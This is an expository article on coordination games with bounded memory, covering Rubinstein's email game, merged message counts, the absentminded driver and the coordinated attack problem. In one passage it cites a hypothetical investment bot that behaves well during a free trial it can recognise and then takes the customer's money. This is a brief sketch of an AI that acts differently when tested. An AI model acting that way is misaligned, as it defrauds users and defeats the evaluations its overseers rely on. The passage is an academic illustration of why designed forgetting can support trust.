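# Bounded memory and imperfect recall in multi-agent coordination games

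## Coordination games and the ways an agent's memory can be limited

In a coordination game, each player wants to match what the other does, and there is more than one way to match. For example, two people who have lost each other in a strange town want to go to the same place, and the station works as well as the market square if both choose it. Each person's best choice depends on what she expects the other to do, and that expectation depends on what she has seen and still remembers.

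Most of game theory assumes that players remember everything. Models of bounded memory drop that assumption and put a fixed limit on what an agent can store and condition its actions on. These models are relevant to software as well as people, because engineers often have reasons to build forgetting in, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Imperfect-Recall Games*. Their examples include a driving assistant that must judge how skilled its driver is without permission to store information about that person, and an AI agent that has to act in the real world without knowing how it acted in an earlier simulated test. Designed forgetting also follows predictable rules, which makes it easier to model than human forgetting.

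### Two equilibria and two ways to rank them

Suppose Ada and Ben each choose High or Low without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and 0 if their choices differ.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. High–High is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone falls from 2 to 0. Low–Low is one too. Both players would rather be at High–High, but neither can get there alone, and the attempt costs her the 1 she already has. (There is also an equilibrium in which each player picks High at random one time in three. It gives each of them 2/3 on average, which is worse than either kind of matching.)

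High–High is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, meaning it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. There is little reason to play Low in this game. Even if Ada has no idea what Ben will do and treats his two actions as equally likely, she earns an average of 1 from High and 1/2 from Low.

Things change once the better outcome carries a risk. Dulleck (2002), in *The E-Mail Game Revisited*, uses a game with a safe action A and a risky action B, in which M is the gain from coordinating on B and L is the loss to a player who tries B alone. With M = 10 and L = 11 the payoffs are these, Ada's first:

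| | Ben plays A | Ben plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Ada plays A | 0, 0 | 1, −11 |
| Ada plays B | −11, 1 | 10, 10 |

There are again two ways to match, and B–B is payoff-dominant by a wide margin. If Ada thinks Ben is equally likely to take either action, A earns her 0.5 on average and B earns her (10 − 11)/2 = −0.5. In a symmetric two-action game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best under that belief. Here it is A–A, so payoff dominance and risk dominance favor different equilibria.

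The same arithmetic shows how confident Ada must be that Ben will play B before B is her better choice. If she gives this probability q, A earns her q and B earns her 10q − 11(1 − q), which is 21q − 11. B is better only when q exceeds 0.55. A smaller loss would lower this threshold. With L = 8 it would be about 0.47, and both criteria would then select B. Players don't always follow either criterion. Payoff dominance selects what they would agree on if they could trust the agreement, while risk dominance selects what a player does when she has no evidence about the other. Real players usually have some evidence about each other, and how much of it they can use depends on their memory.

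### Knowledge, common knowledge and information sets

Game theorists describe what a player knows using information sets. An information set is a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart when choosing, so she must act the same way in all of them. She knows a fact if it holds in every situation in the set. For example, a player who can see a green light but has no watch knows that the light is green but doesn't know the hour. She may believe there is a 70 per cent chance that it is noon, and she can act on that belief, but she cannot plan to do one thing at noon and another at one o'clock. The available actions must also be the same throughout an information set, since otherwise she could use them to tell the situations apart.

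A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An announcement to a whole room comes close to producing common knowledge, but private messages do not seem to, because each confirmation adds only one more level of "she knows that I know" and the number of levels stays finite. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) described a game in which two machines automatically confirm each other's messages until one is lost. He showed that even a very large finite number of levels can leave the players in a quite different position from common knowledge.

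Two situations can be in the same information set because the player never learned what distinguishes them or because she learned it and forgot. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate both cases with a penalty kick. The shooter picks left or right once before the whistle and again just before she strikes the ball, and the shot works only if the two choices agree. By the second choice she has forgotten the first. The goalkeeper, who never learned her choices, has to jump without knowing where the ball will go.

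### The test for perfect recall

The formal test for perfect recall uses what Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, call the player's experience. In a situation h where the player has to choose, its experience exp(h) is the ordered list of the information sets it has passed through and the actions it took at each, ending with its current information set. The player has perfect recall if exp(h) = exp(h′) for any two situations h and h′ in the same information set, and imperfect recall otherwise.

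The shooter's first information set is I₁ and her second is I₂. I₂ contains two situations, with experiences (I₁, left, I₂) and (I₁, right, I₂). These differ, so she fails the test. The goalkeeper has a single information set J and no earlier choices, so his experience is (J) whatever the shooter did, and he passes. The test also detects forgotten observations. If a card player sees whether a card is red or black, makes a bid, and later cannot remember the colour, her two possible experiences have different first entries, one for red and one for black, so she fails too.

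The list contains only the player's own information sets and actions. Other players' actions matter only to the extent that this player could observe them.

A failed test does not necessarily mean that anyone's memory failed. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a driver with a perfect mental picture of every junction may still be unable to tell that the current one is the seventeenth. They also cite Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which the "player" is an organisation whose many agents share the same interests but cannot tell each other everything.

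### Four limits that are easy to confuse

The simplest limit on memory is merged information. Dulleck imagines a message counter that cannot display 18, so it stays on 17 for two turns and then jumps to 19. Someone who reads it only at the end has one information set covering both 17 and 18, whereas the reader of a working counter has two. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) gives a general definition. One game is a coarsening of another for a given player if both have the same tree and payoffs and each of that player's information sets in the coarser game is a union of information sets from the finer one. This definition does not depend on time or forgetting, and it covers message counts that a player in the email game cannot tell apart.

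In a repeated game, bounded recall means that a player's strategy depends only on the last k rounds. Suppose Ada and Ben play the High–Low game every day, and k = 1 for Ada. If they both played High yesterday, her choice today does not depend on whether Ben played Low every day last month.

*Information Flows and Memory in Games* (Battigalli and Generoso, 2022) describes memory limits of this kind by listing the histories that an agent cannot rule out. An agent that has observed 0, 0, 1 and kept only the last item cannot rule out 001, 011, 101 or 111. All four have three items because the definition assumes that the agent still knows how many items it has observed. Without that count, the agent also could not rule out 1, 01 or 11, which brings the total to seven. The count lets an agent change its action on day 100 after a long run of identical days, which it could not do with a rule that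 looks only at the last few rounds.

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes an action, and the events of the round determine which state comes next. Suppose Ada's machine has three states, "clean", "warned" and "closed". It begins in "clean" and plays High. If Ben plays Low, it moves to "warned", where it still plays High, and if he plays Low again, it moves to "closed" and plays Low forever. Suppose Ben plays Low on day 3, High for the next hundred days, and Low on day 104. The machine is still in "warned" when the second Low arrives, so it plays Low on day 105. If day 104 had been Ben's first Low, it would have played High. A strategy that depends only on the last 50 rounds cannot distinguish the two cases, because those rounds are the same in both.

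So an automaton can remember one old fact forever if it uses a state to store it. The harsher rule of playing Low forever after a single Low would not show how this differs from remembering only recent rounds, because a one-round memory would include Ada's own Low from the day before, which is enough to follow the rule. Any rule based on the last k rounds is also an automaton, with one state for each record it might be looking at. For k = 2 in this game, there are 16 full records and 5 shorter ones for the opening days. No finite automaton can keep an exact running total without limit, and Ada's cannot distinguish two offences from twenty.

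An agent is absentminded if a single play of the game can pass through the same information set more than once. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a driver has to leave the motorway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. He cannot tell which junction he is at, so the two form a single information set I, and one journey can pass through it twice. He lacks perfect recall because his experience differs between two junctions in the same information set. It is (I) at the first and (I, continue, I) at the second.

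The absentminded driver gets 0 if he plans to exit and 1 if he plans to continue, but he can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each junction, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p². This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell with the general result that a lone decision maker can gain from such randomising only if it is absentminded. Battigalli and Generoso give an example of forgetting without absentmindedness, in which Alice has left home and cannot remember whether she locked the door. She has imperfect recall, but she knows that she has already left, and no single course of events takes her through the same information set twice.

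These limits overlap more than their names suggest. Battigalli and Generoso reproduce the absentminded driver's problem by having every junction send him the same message and letting him remember only the last message he received. By the same reasoning, an agent that remembers only the last k rounds and has no clock is absentminded whenever the same k rounds occur twice in one play of the game. A modeller can avoid this by limiting the agent's strategies instead of its knowledge, though the resulting behaviour may be the same.

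### Whether losing count is a form of forgetting

Under these definitions, a player in the email game has perfect recall however badly she loses count of the messages. Each player learns how many messages her machine sent, then chooses once between A and B. She has no earlier decisions, so her experience when she chooses consists of a single information set. If she cannot tell 17 from 18, or cannot tell apart any of the counts from 17 upwards, those counts belong to the same information set and her experience is identical at each of them, as perfect recall requires. Formally, losing count only makes her information partition (the division of situations into information sets) coarser.

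Losing count is imperfect recall only if the player in the model observes the messages one by one and then forgets some of them. The standard description of a game cannot represent this, because it specifies a player's information only at points where she acts. Battigalli and Generoso therefore add the notion of an "alert" player, who receives information without necessarily having a choice to make. If the player is alert at every message, the history that stops at 18 messages contains an information set ("eighteen sent") that the history that stops at 17 lacks. If she still cannot tell the two histories apart when she chooses, the game fails the test for perfect recall, because her experiences in them differ.

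Dulleck attributes the lost count either to some cognitive inability of the player or to a technical fault in the machine. *A note on the E-mail game* (Dulleck 1997) lists "Imperfect recall" among its keywords, a label that fits a forgetful player but not a faulty counter. Its abstract refers more neutrally to restricting the information that one player can utilise. Which explanation is used hardly matters for working out the equilibria, because the player chooses only once and the partition at that moment is the same in both versions.

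The cause of imperfect recall matters to anyone who wants to repair it. Battigalli and Generoso prove that every information partition, including those that fail the test for perfect recall, can arise from some combination of the rules of the game and the players' memories, so one cannot identify the cause from the partition alone. Perfect recall can likewise come from players with perfect memories or from rules that keep past information available to them. Chess on an online platform is their example of such rules, because the full list of moves stays on view, unlike in a friendly game where nobody writes the moves down. A log of everything a player has seen would restore a count she forgot, but it would not help if her counter never showed that count.

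### An equilibrium that exists and an equilibrium that players reach

An equilibrium exists if no player who expected it would want to do anything else. To select it, the players must also end up playing it. High–High and Low–Low are both equilibria in Ada and Ben's first game, and the definition of Nash equilibrium does not determine which one they will reach. That depends on what they have seen each other do, how they learn from it, and how much risk they will bear along the way.

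Dulleck shows that merged counts allow players to coordinate on B, which means that an additional, payoff-dominant equilibrium exists. The equilibrium in which both players always choose A remains.

Berker and colleagues describe another case in which forgetting creates an equilibrium. An investment bot deals with a customer first in a free trial and then with real money. A bot that remembers the trial will behave well until it has the money and then take it, so the customer refuses to deal with it from the start. A bot that cannot tell the two stages apart would risk being caught in the trial if it cheated, so it cooperates in both, and the customer can trust it. But forgetting can also remove equilibria. In the penalty kick game of Tewolde and colleagues, no Nash equilibrium exists if the shooter has to randomise separately at each of her two choices. The goalkeeper exploits any bias toward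 one side, and an even split at both choices makes the shooter spoil her own shot.

Proofs can settle which equilibria exist under a given memory limit, but finding out which one the players reach takes a model of how they learn, or an experiment. For each limit, we therefore have to determine whether it creates a good equilibrium, removes a bad one, or changes which of the existing equilibria the players reach.

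## Why the email game blocks coordination

Losing count of messages can help players only if an exact count harms them, and in Rubinstein's email game it harms them a great deal. Both players keep choosing the safe action A no matter how many messages their machines have exchanged, even when both know that coordinating on B would give them higher payoffs.

### The coordinated attack problem

The email game is closely related to the coordinated attack problem. Jim Gray formalised that problem in 1978, and it became the first in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable, as Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) recount in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*.

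Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, tell roughly this story. Two divisions of an army camp on hills above a valley where the enemy is waiting. The first general learns whether the enemy is prepared. A joint attack at dawn will win if the enemy is unprepared, but a division that attacks alone will lose, and so will any attack on a prepared enemy. The generals can communicate only through messengers, who may get lost or be captured. They want a plan under which nobody ever attacks a prepared enemy, nobody ever attacks alone, and the two divisions sometimes attack together.

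No such plan exists. The second general cannot attack without a message, because the enemy may be prepared. The first cannot attack without a confirmation, because his message may not have arrived. The second then cannot attack until he knows that his confirmation arrived, and so on. Each message that arrives settles the recipient's doubt but leaves the sender unsure whether it arrived.

The proof depends on requiring that nobody ever attacks alone. If the generals tolerate a small risk, some plans nearly always work. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum analyse one by Varghese and Lynch, in which one participant rolls a die with R sides and attaches the result to its messages. After R rounds everyone decides, and the chance that they decide differently is 1/R, or one per cent for 100 rounds. Participants in such a plan follow the algorithm. Rubinstein's players also accept risks, but each cares only about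 her own payoff, which is enough to make coordination fail again.

### The game

Call player 1 Ada and player 2 Ben. Chance picks state a with probability 1 − p = 0.6 and state b with probability p = 0.4. With M = 10 and L = 11, Rubinstein's payoffs in state a are these, Ada's first:

| State a | Ben plays A | Ben plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Ada plays A | 10, 10 | 0, −11 |
| Ada plays B | −11, 0 | 0, 0 |

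In state b the good outcome moves to the opposite corner:

| State b | Ben plays A | Ben plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Ada plays A | 0, 0 | 0, −11 |
| Ada plays B | −11, 0 | 10, 10 |

In both states a player who tries B alone loses 11 and the other gets 0. (Dulleck's version gives the other player 1, which makes A slightly more attractive.)

Only Ada learns the state. If it is a, her machine sends nothing. If it is b, her machine sends Ben's machine a message, his machine automatically confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Each message fails with probability e = 0.01, independently of the others, so in state b the machines send 100 messages on average. Ada and Ben have no control over the messages. Each sees only how many messages their own machine sent, and then chooses A or B.

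Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, lists the possible situations in order. With the running numbers, the list begins like this:

| State | Ada's count | Ben's count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.004 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0.00396 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 0.00392 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 0.00388 |

When Ada's count is 0, she knows that the state is a and that Ben's count is also 0. Every other information set, for either player, contains two neighbouring rows. When Ben's screen shows 0, he cannot tell whether the state is a or Ada's first message was lost. When Ada's screen shows 1, she cannot tell whether her message or Ben's confirmation was lost. When it shows 2, she knows that Ben knows the state is b, but not whether he knows that she knows this about him.

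### The induction

Suppose Ada plays A when she knows the state is a, and Ben's screen shows 0. From his point of view, the probability of state a is (1 − p)/(1 − p + pe) = 0.6/0.604, or about 0.993. Playing A earns him at least 9.93 on average and playing B at most −10.86, so he plays A.

The standard assumption here is that p is below one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, for example, sets it at 0.49. This assumption is much stricter than this step requires. With e = 0.01, Ben would still play A at a count of 0 even if p were 0.99, because the first message is so rarely lost.

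Now suppose the state is b and Ada's screen shows 1. Either her message failed, which has probability e, or it arrived and Ben's confirmation failed, which has probability (1 − e)e. The probability that her own message failed is therefore

z = e / (e + (1 − e)e) = 1/(2 − e) ≈ 0.5025.

This is slightly above one half because Ben's confirmation could fail only if her message had already got through. If her message failed, Ben's screen shows 0 and he plays A. Even if he would play B at a count of 1, her expected payoff from B is only

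−11 × 0.5025 + 10 × 0.4975 ≈ −0.55,

while A gives her 0. So she plays A, although she knows that the state is b.

When Ben's screen shows 1, either his confirmation failed, in which case Ada's screen still shows 1 and she plays A, or it arrived and her next message failed. The odds are the same as before, so B is again worth at most −0.55 and he plays A. The same reasoning then applies to Ada at 2, Ben at 2, Ada at 3, and every later count. At each step, a player thinks it slightly more likely than not that the last message her machine sent never arrived, in which case, by the previous step, the other player would choose A.

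Suppose both players agree on a cutoff T of 10, so that each plays B from a count of 10 upwards. When Ada's screen shows exactly 10, the chance that Ben's shows 9 is 0.5025, so she would rather wait for 11. Once she waits for 11, Ben has the same reason to wait at 10. Every finite cutoff fails for the same reason. A more reliable line does not help, because even with e at one in a million, playing B at the cutoff would still be worth about −0.5.

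Liang states that there is exactly one Nash equilibrium in which player 1 chooses A in state a, and that in this equilibrium both players choose A whatever their screens show. Each player's expected payoff is (1 − p)M, which is 6 here, compared with 10 if they could both choose the right action in each state.

The condition about state a is necessary. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2015) point out in *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* that the game has another equilibrium, in which both players always choose B. They get 0 in state a, but Ada cannot gain by switching to A alone, because she would still get 0. Each player's expected payoff is pM = 4. This equilibrium would disappear if B–B in state a gave the players even a slightly negative payoff. Morris and Shin's generals have no such equilibrium, because attacking a prepared enemy always gives them a negative payoff.

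### A small temptation with a large cost

Under a simple rule, Ada plays B whenever the state is b, and Ben plays B whenever he has received at least one message. They miscoordinate only if the first message fails, which has probability 0.004. Ada's expected payoff would be 9.92 and Ben's 9.96.

The rule fails because Ada would switch to A at a count of 1. Switching there saves her 0.55, and she sees that count with probability 0.008, so before she sees the screen the switch is worth about 0.0044. That is much less than the nearly 4 that each player gets from the rule, but Ada cannot promise not to switch. Ben knows this, so he also plays A at a count of 1, and the induction continues to higher counts.

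According to Morris and Shin, this failure occurs only if the players cannot commit themselves before the messages start and their interests differ. Their interests differ because, if only one of them plays B, each would rather it be the other. Generals who could bind themselves to battle orders, or who shared every loss, could attack together with high probability. Morris and Shin therefore expect coordination to be easier among computer processors, which typically follow the protocol their designers give them, than among people with their own objectives.

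### Which assumptions matter

In the inductive step, Ada prefers A at the cutoff only if L is greater than M(1 − e), which is 9.9 in the running example, so the usual condition that L is at least M is sufficient. With L = 8, B would be worth about 0.95 to her at a count of 1, so she would play B as soon as she learned that the state was b. Ben would play B after one message, and the simple rule above would be an equilibrium.

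A must therefore be at least approximately risk-dominant in state b. Oyama (2023), in *Email Game*, describes the induction as contagion, meaning that if a player is certain to take the risk-dominant action at one count, that action is the best choice at the next. Contagion can also produce a good outcome, as in Oyama's version, where joint investment is both risk-dominant and better for everyone. The first player is certain to invest when her count is lowest, so by the same induction both players invest at every count.

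Changing the order of the messages can also make coordination possible, but not every change does. Grafenhofer and Kuhle let chance decide who learns the state and sends the first message, without telling the players who was chosen, and the result still holds. In an exercise by Liang, two spies report to a home base, which replies to both once it has heard from both. There the result requires L to be greater than 3M because, when messages rarely fail, any of four lost messages is about equally likely to have stopped the exchange, and only one of those losses leaves the other spy a step behind. With L = 11 and M = 10, the spies could coordinate. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) similarly finds that players can coordinate when a mediator informs both on equal terms, provided that messages fail rarely enough.

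Switching off the confirmations also restores coordination. In Morris and Shin's version, the first general sends one message and gets no reply. If Ada does the same when the state is b, she thinks Ben has received her message with probability 0.99, so her expected payoff from B is about 9.8. Ben plays B if he receives the message, and the simple rule is an equilibrium again. Rubinstein noted more generally that a technical limit on the number of messages can bring coordination back. Players who accept some risk can therefore coordinate without common knowledge. Ada and Ben have none in the one-message version, and they still coordinate almost every time the state is b. *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (2014) describes the lesson usually drawn from these proofs, that coordination is impossible when common knowledge is unattainable, but this is too broad for such players. Confirmations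 prevent coordination in the email game because they give each player a new reason to doubt at every count.

Coordination can fail in the same way even when messages are never lost. Morris and Shin describe a single message that is equally likely to arrive at once or after a short delay of d seconds. The generals have no synchronised clocks. Each gains while both are attacking, but loses at a higher rate while attacking alone. Suppose the second general plans to attack y seconds after receiving the message. At y seconds after sending it, the first general knows there is only an even chance that the second has started, so he waits until y + d. The second general doesn't know whether the message was delayed, so he then wants to wait y + d seconds after receiving it, which gives the first a reason to wait even longer. No pair of finite waiting times satisfies both generals, so neither ever attacks.

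The induction proceeds one count at a time, so it requires players to tell each count from the next. Dulleck removes some of that information by merging counts, while Grafenhofer and Kuhle add some. In their story, a general sees from a distance that someone has entered the other camp. In the model, each player gets a signal of the other's count that is occasionally one too high. If the signal is accurate enough, there are equilibria in which both play B at high counts. In the most efficient of these, one player relies mainly on the messages and the other mainly on the signal.

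### When both players pay for a mismatch

Under Rubinstein's payoffs, a mismatch penalizes only the player who chose B. To see how much the result depends on this, let c be the payoff to a player who chooses A when the other chooses B. In state b, B is the better choice if the probability that the other player chooses B exceeds 11/(21 − c).

| Payoff to the A-player in a mismatch | Probability of B needed |
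|---|---|
| 1 (Dulleck) | 0.55 |
| 0 (Rubinstein) | 0.524 |
| −11 (both players lose L) | 0.344 |

For a player at the cutoff, this probability is at most 0.4975, which is too low to justify playing B in the first two rows but easily high enough in the third. The third row follows a variant by Morris and Shin, in which a mismatch costs both generals the same large amount and coordination becomes possible. At a count of 1, Ada still expects −0.55 from B, but she now expects −5.47 from A, because Ben may well have received her message and be playing B. She therefore plays B, Ben plays B after one message, and each expects about 9.92. Coordination would still be possible if a mismatch cost the A-player only a little more than 1.1, about a tenth of what the B-player loses.

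The equilibrium in which both always play A survives this change, so shared losses make coordination possible but do not guarantee it. Morris and Shin show that if the generals share the losses and the enemy is unprepared with high enough probability, an equilibrium with a near-certain joint attack exists under any communication protocol, not just the email game's chain of confirmations.

### The screen that shows 17

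Rubinstein did not expect people to behave as his theorem describes. He found it hard to imagine that a player whose screen showed 17 would not play B when L is only slightly larger than M and messages rarely fail. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) notes that this was speculation, because he ran no experiment. Its own experiment, which used a different coordination game, supports his guess to some extent. Participants tried to coordinate with only shared knowledge, and the paper's explanation is that a moderate number of levels of shared knowledge becomes effectively indistinguishable from common knowledge.

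Playing B at a count of 17 can be reasonable. If Ben plays B from a count of 10 upwards, Ada is certain to get a payoff of 10 by also playing B at 17. The theorem shows only that the two players' cutoffs cannot both be best responses to each other, because a player whose count is exactly at the cutoff would rather wait. Players who do not reason that far may still coordinate well.

Rubinstein's phrase "almost common knowledge" is also open to objection. It suggests that the players get closer to common knowledge as e shrinks, and by one measure they do, because high message counts become more likely. In state b, the probability that both screens reach at least 17 is about 72 per cent with e = 0.01 and 99.7 per cent with e = 0.0001. But a player at any given count remains about as unsure of the other's count as before, since the probability that the player's last message failed only moves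 from 0.5025 to 0.500025.

Liang makes the objection in terms of information sets. If e is exactly zero, only two situations have positive probability, state a with no messages and state b with an endless exchange, and both players can tell them apart. If e is positive, however small, an endless exchange has probability zero and the players face the whole infinite list of overlapping information sets. A small e may therefore be quite unlike e = 0, and the jump in behaviour is less surprising than the phrase "almost common knowledge" suggests. Morris and Shin reach a similar conclusion using common p-belief, which replaces knowledge with belief of at least probability p at every level. For any p of one half or more, the players in the email game never have common p-belief that the state is b, however many messages they send.

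## How losing count makes coordination possible again

Each step of the email game's induction depends on a player thinking it slightly more likely than not that her last message never arrived. A limit on the number of messages, or on a player's ability to count them, can change that belief at one step, which can be enough to restore coordination.

### Stopping the messages

The simplest limit is the one that Rubinstein noted, in which the machines stop after a fixed number of messages. Provided both players know the number, whoever sends the last permitted message is in the same position as Ada in the one-message version of the game. If the other player chooses B on receiving it, her own expected payoff from B is

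e(−L) + (1 − e)M = −0.11 + 9.9 = 9.79.

A coordinating equilibrium exists whenever this expression is positive. With M = 10 and L = 11, it is positive for any loss probability below about 0.476.

The old induction still applies at every earlier count, so the players cannot agree to act sooner. As de Jaegher (2007), in *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game*, restates the result, there is only one strict equilibrium in which Ada chooses A in state a and B is ever played. (In a strict equilibrium, a player who deviates alone does worse.) Each player chooses B only if every message that could have reached that player did so. A higher limit therefore means that more messages have to get through:

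| Messages allowed | Chance that both choose B in state b | Ada's expected payoff | Ben's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 9.916 | 9.960 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 9.920 | 9.877 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 9.838 | 9.881 |
| 33 | 0.718 | 8.839 | 8.871 |

Only limits of one and two messages are efficient, because both players prefer a limit of one to any limit above two. They disagree about which of the two is better, because Ada bears the risk of playing B alone when the limit is one, and Ben bears it when the limit is two, which allows a confirmation. Ada gains only 0.004 from the confirmation, while Ben loses 0.083.

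Some institutions have rules of this kind. In *Three is a crowd*, De Jaegher and Rosenkranz (2009) cite a military rule that fighter pilots confirm each message once and do not confirm the confirmation. De Jaegher gives the example of the postal acceptance rule in contract law, which binds a person who accepts an offer by letter as soon as he posts it. If the acceptance counted only once he knew the letter had arrived, the parties might never finish acknowledging each other's letters.

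The advice to keep exchanges short does not apply to larger groups. De Jaegher (2015), in *Beneficial Long Communication in the Multi-Player Electronic Mail Game*, finds that when more than two players have to act together, they may be able to coordinate on requiring only a few of the available confirmations. Allowing more confirmations can then make joint action more likely, or possible where it was impossible before.

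### Two counts that look the same

A limit on messages ends the exchange for both players. Dulleck shows that a much smaller defect is enough to make coordination possible. The machines can exchange messages forever, Ben can count perfectly, and Ada's only defect is that she cannot tell 17 from 18.

When Ada has one of these two counts, there are four situations she might be in. Suppose Ben plays B from a count of 17 upwards:

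| Ada's true count | Ben's count | Probability, given that Ada is at 17 or 18 | Ben's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 16 | 0.254 | A |
| 17 | 17 | 0.251 | B |
| 18 | 17 | 0.249 | B |
| 18 | 18 | 0.246 | B |

Ben plays A only in the first row. B is therefore worth −11 × 0.254 + 10 × 0.746, or about 4.67, to Ada, and A is worth 0. If she had an exact count of 17, only the first two rows would be possible, and B would be worth −0.55.

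Ben's plan must also be his best reply to Ada's. When his screen shows 16, Ada is either at 16, where she plays A, or at 17, where she plays B. The first is slightly more likely, so B is worth −0.55 to him and he plays A. When his screen shows 17, Ada is at 17 or 18. She cannot tell these apart and plays B at both, so B is worth 10 to him. At 18 and above, he is also certain that she plays B. Ada plays A at 16 because Ben is then at 15 or 16, where he plays A. She plays B from 19 upwards because Ben is then at 18 or more, where he plays B, so neither player gains by deviating.

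The calculation is nearly the same for any merged pair T and T + 1 with T at least 1. If T is 1, Ben's count just below the cutoff is 0. At that count he thinks state a is overwhelmingly likely, which gives him an even stronger reason to play A.

Both players choose B in state b if both counts reach T, which requires 2T − 1 messages to arrive. They all arrive with probability (1 − e)^(2T−1), which is 0.99 for T = 1 and about 0.72 for T = 17. For T = 17, the players do exactly as well as they would if their machines stopped after 33 messages.

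Dulleck's corollary gives both players the cutoff T, which is right when Ada is the one who loses count. If Ben confuses 17 with 18 and Ada counts exactly, she still has good reason to play A at 17, since Ben is more likely than not at 16. She therefore waits until 18, which requires one more message to arrive. De Jaegher and Rosenkranz summarise Dulleck's result as showing that players with imperfect recall can coordinate on requiring only a few messages. That is true if the merged counts come early. The players cannot choose a cutoff below the count where the merging starts, because the original induction still holds there.

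A merged pair in the middle of an otherwise perfect count is a little odd as a model of how people count. Dulleck defends it by arguing that people muddle large numbers that are close together, such as 1389 and 1394, but not 1389 and 10394, and that they start paying attention again when they reach a prominent number. He considers a complete and permanent loss of count less realistic. He also says that he doesn't find the email game an especially realistic model of communication, or these forms of bounded rationality especially intuitive. But he believes that people don't carry out every step when they reason inductively, and he uses merged counts to model the missing steps.

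### How much has to be merged

Dulleck's general condition concerns the information set at which a player would first choose B. The situations in that set, taken in order, divide into a head and a tail. The head is the opening run of situations that all lie in a single information set of the other player, who therefore takes the same action in each. The tail is the rest. In the table above, the head is the first row and the tail is the other three.

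At a cutoff, the other player chooses A in the head and B in the tail. If the head has probability h, B is worth −hL + (1 − h)M. Under Rubinstein's payoffs A is worth 0, so B is better when

h < M/(M + L).

With the running example's numbers, the right-hand side is 10/21, or about 0.476. As e approaches zero, the situations within a finite information set become equally likely, and h approaches the head's share of them. In Rubinstein's game this share is one half, which is too high because it exceeds 0.476. Merging two counts lowers it to one quarter.

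Dulleck's condition is slightly stricter, because in his game a player who chooses A gets 1 when the other chooses B. A is then worth 1 − h, so the head's share has to be below (M − 1)/(M + L − 1), which is 0.45 here. He adds that if M = L, it is enough for the head to contain fewer situations than the tail. That holds exactly under Rubinstein's payoffs, but under Dulleck's, when M and L are both 10, a head of 10 situations out of 21 would be slightly too large.

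Merging two counts is enough for any L below about 29. A larger loss requires a longer run of merged counts. If L were 100, for example, B would be worth playing only if Ada could not tell six consecutive counts apart. Even a complete loss of count from T onwards leaves the head with probability e, because the message that would have brought Ben up to T may have failed. With e = 0.01, therefore, no amount of merging could make B worth playing if L were above 990. For any given L, the problem disappears if messages are reliable enough.

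Unequal failure rates can also shrink the head, according to a result by Dimitri (2004) that De Jaegher and Rosenkranz cite. Suppose Ada's messages fail with probability 0.005 and Ben's with probability 0.01. When no confirmation comes, Ada thinks there is only about one chance in three that her own message failed. B is worth about 2.98 to her at a count of 1, even though she can count perfectly. Merged counts and unequal failure rates both give a player at the cutoff better odds that the other player has reached his, but merged counts do so without any change to the line.

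### Counts that the players still see exactly

Suppose Ada's screen shows 40. She is certain of the number, and her beliefs about Ben's count, which is 39 or 40, are the same as in Rubinstein's game. In that game she plays A, but if she would have confused 17 with 18 had her screen shown either, she plays B.

The difference is what Ben does at 39 and 40. In the original game he plays A at both, because of a chain of reasoning that runs back count by count to zero. With the merged pair, the chain stops at 17. Ben is sure that Ada plays B at 17 and 18, so he plays B at 17. Ada is then sure of him at 19 (he is at 18 or 19), and the same certainty holds at every higher count.

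Dulleck stresses that the limit does not have to affect a player at the moment of decision. In the running example, Ada's count ends at 17 or 18 in only about 2.9 per cent of the plays in state b, yet the players coordinate in about 72 per cent of the plays in that state. In nearly all of the plays where they coordinate, she knows exactly how many messages her machine has sent.

The merged pair also removes the jump in payoffs at e = 0. In Rubinstein's game, the players get 10 each if messages never fail and 6 each if they fail with any positive probability, however small. With 17 and 18 merged, Ben's expected payoff in the coordinating equilibrium is

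(1 − p)M + pM(1 − e)³³,

which is 8.87 for e = 0.01, 9.87 for e = 0.001 and 9.99 for e = 0.0001. Ada's is slightly lower, because she sometimes plays B alone, and it also approaches 10. (Dulleck's paper gives Rubinstein's reduced payoff as pM, but the state in which players still coordinate is a, so it should be (1 − p)M.)

Stephen Morris proposed looking for a model of bounded rationality whose predictions would be much the same under common knowledge and under many levels of knowledge. The abstract of Dulleck's 2007 version presents the paper as an answer to that proposal.

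### Who loses count

Ada and Ben have different roles, because Ada is told the state and Ben has to infer it. Suppose Ada knows that the state is b but ignores the messages until there have been a great many, so all her early counts, from 1 upwards, are merged. She plays B as soon as she knows the state, Ben plays B after one message, and they coordinate with probability 0.99.

Suppose instead that Ben notices nothing until many messages have arrived. His merged counts start at 0, so they include the case where the state is a and no message was ever sent. If he cannot tell 0 from 1, he thinks the state is a with probability 0.98, and he plays A. Merging more of his counts doesn't help, because state a would still have probability 0.6 even if he never noticed any message. Playing B would then earn him −2.6 on average if Ada chose B in state b, whereas A would earn him 6. Ada therefore cannot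 rely on him to play B at the lowest counts. The usual induction applies from the first count he sees exactly, so both players choose A from there on.

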